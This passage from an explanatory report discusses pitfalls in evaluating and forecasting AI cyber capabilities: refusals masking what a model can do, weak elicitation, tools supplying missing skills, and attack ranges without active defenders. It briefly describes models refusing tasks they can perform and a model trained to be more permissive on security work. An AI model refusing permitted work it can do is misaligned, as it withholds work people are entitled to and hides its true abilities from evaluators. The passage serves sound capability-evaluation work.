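Misses are often harder to notice, and refusals are a common cause. A model that can do a task but refuses gets the same score as one that can't do it. Training can reduce refusals without adding much capability. According to *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security tasks, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. Refusals can also make capabilities appear to emerge together. If a developer's models refuse both cyber and biology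 tasks, a skill-attribute model may attribute both sets of failures to one missing skill, and a more permissive version will then seem to gain the two capabilities at once. Evaluators should record refusals separately and, where they can, test a version that does not refuse.

Poor elicitation, a failure to draw out what a model can do, has a similar effect. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says the company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. They had additional training and human expertise, which a routine evaluation doesn't include. AISI likewise expects its results to slightly underestimate open-weight models because it didn't tune its set-up for them. A low score from a quick test is therefore best read as a lower limit on a model's capability.

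To account for tools, the map should list the skills of the whole system, including those of any search engine, specialised software or human expert that works with the model. If a tool supplies a skill, the forecaster marks that skill as present and works out again which one is missing. A capability that seemed a year away may then depend only on someone connecting the model to the tool.

Skills missing from the map can cause errors in either direction. The ranges in AISI's July comparison had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Attacking a well-defended network may require a skill that the map has no column for, so success on those ranges could be a false alarm about such networks. The three ranges in AISI's December tests had stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro still performed about as well as Mythos 5, although neither model completed the hardest of AISI's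 ranges.

Forecasters miss a dangerous combination when a model reaches it by a route that is not on the map, without the skill they are waiting for. One safeguard is to test for the combination directly from time to time, even when the model seems to lack a skill that the map lists as necessary. If the model succeeds, the map is wrong, and forecasters should give less weight to every other forecast that depends on the same skill appearing first.
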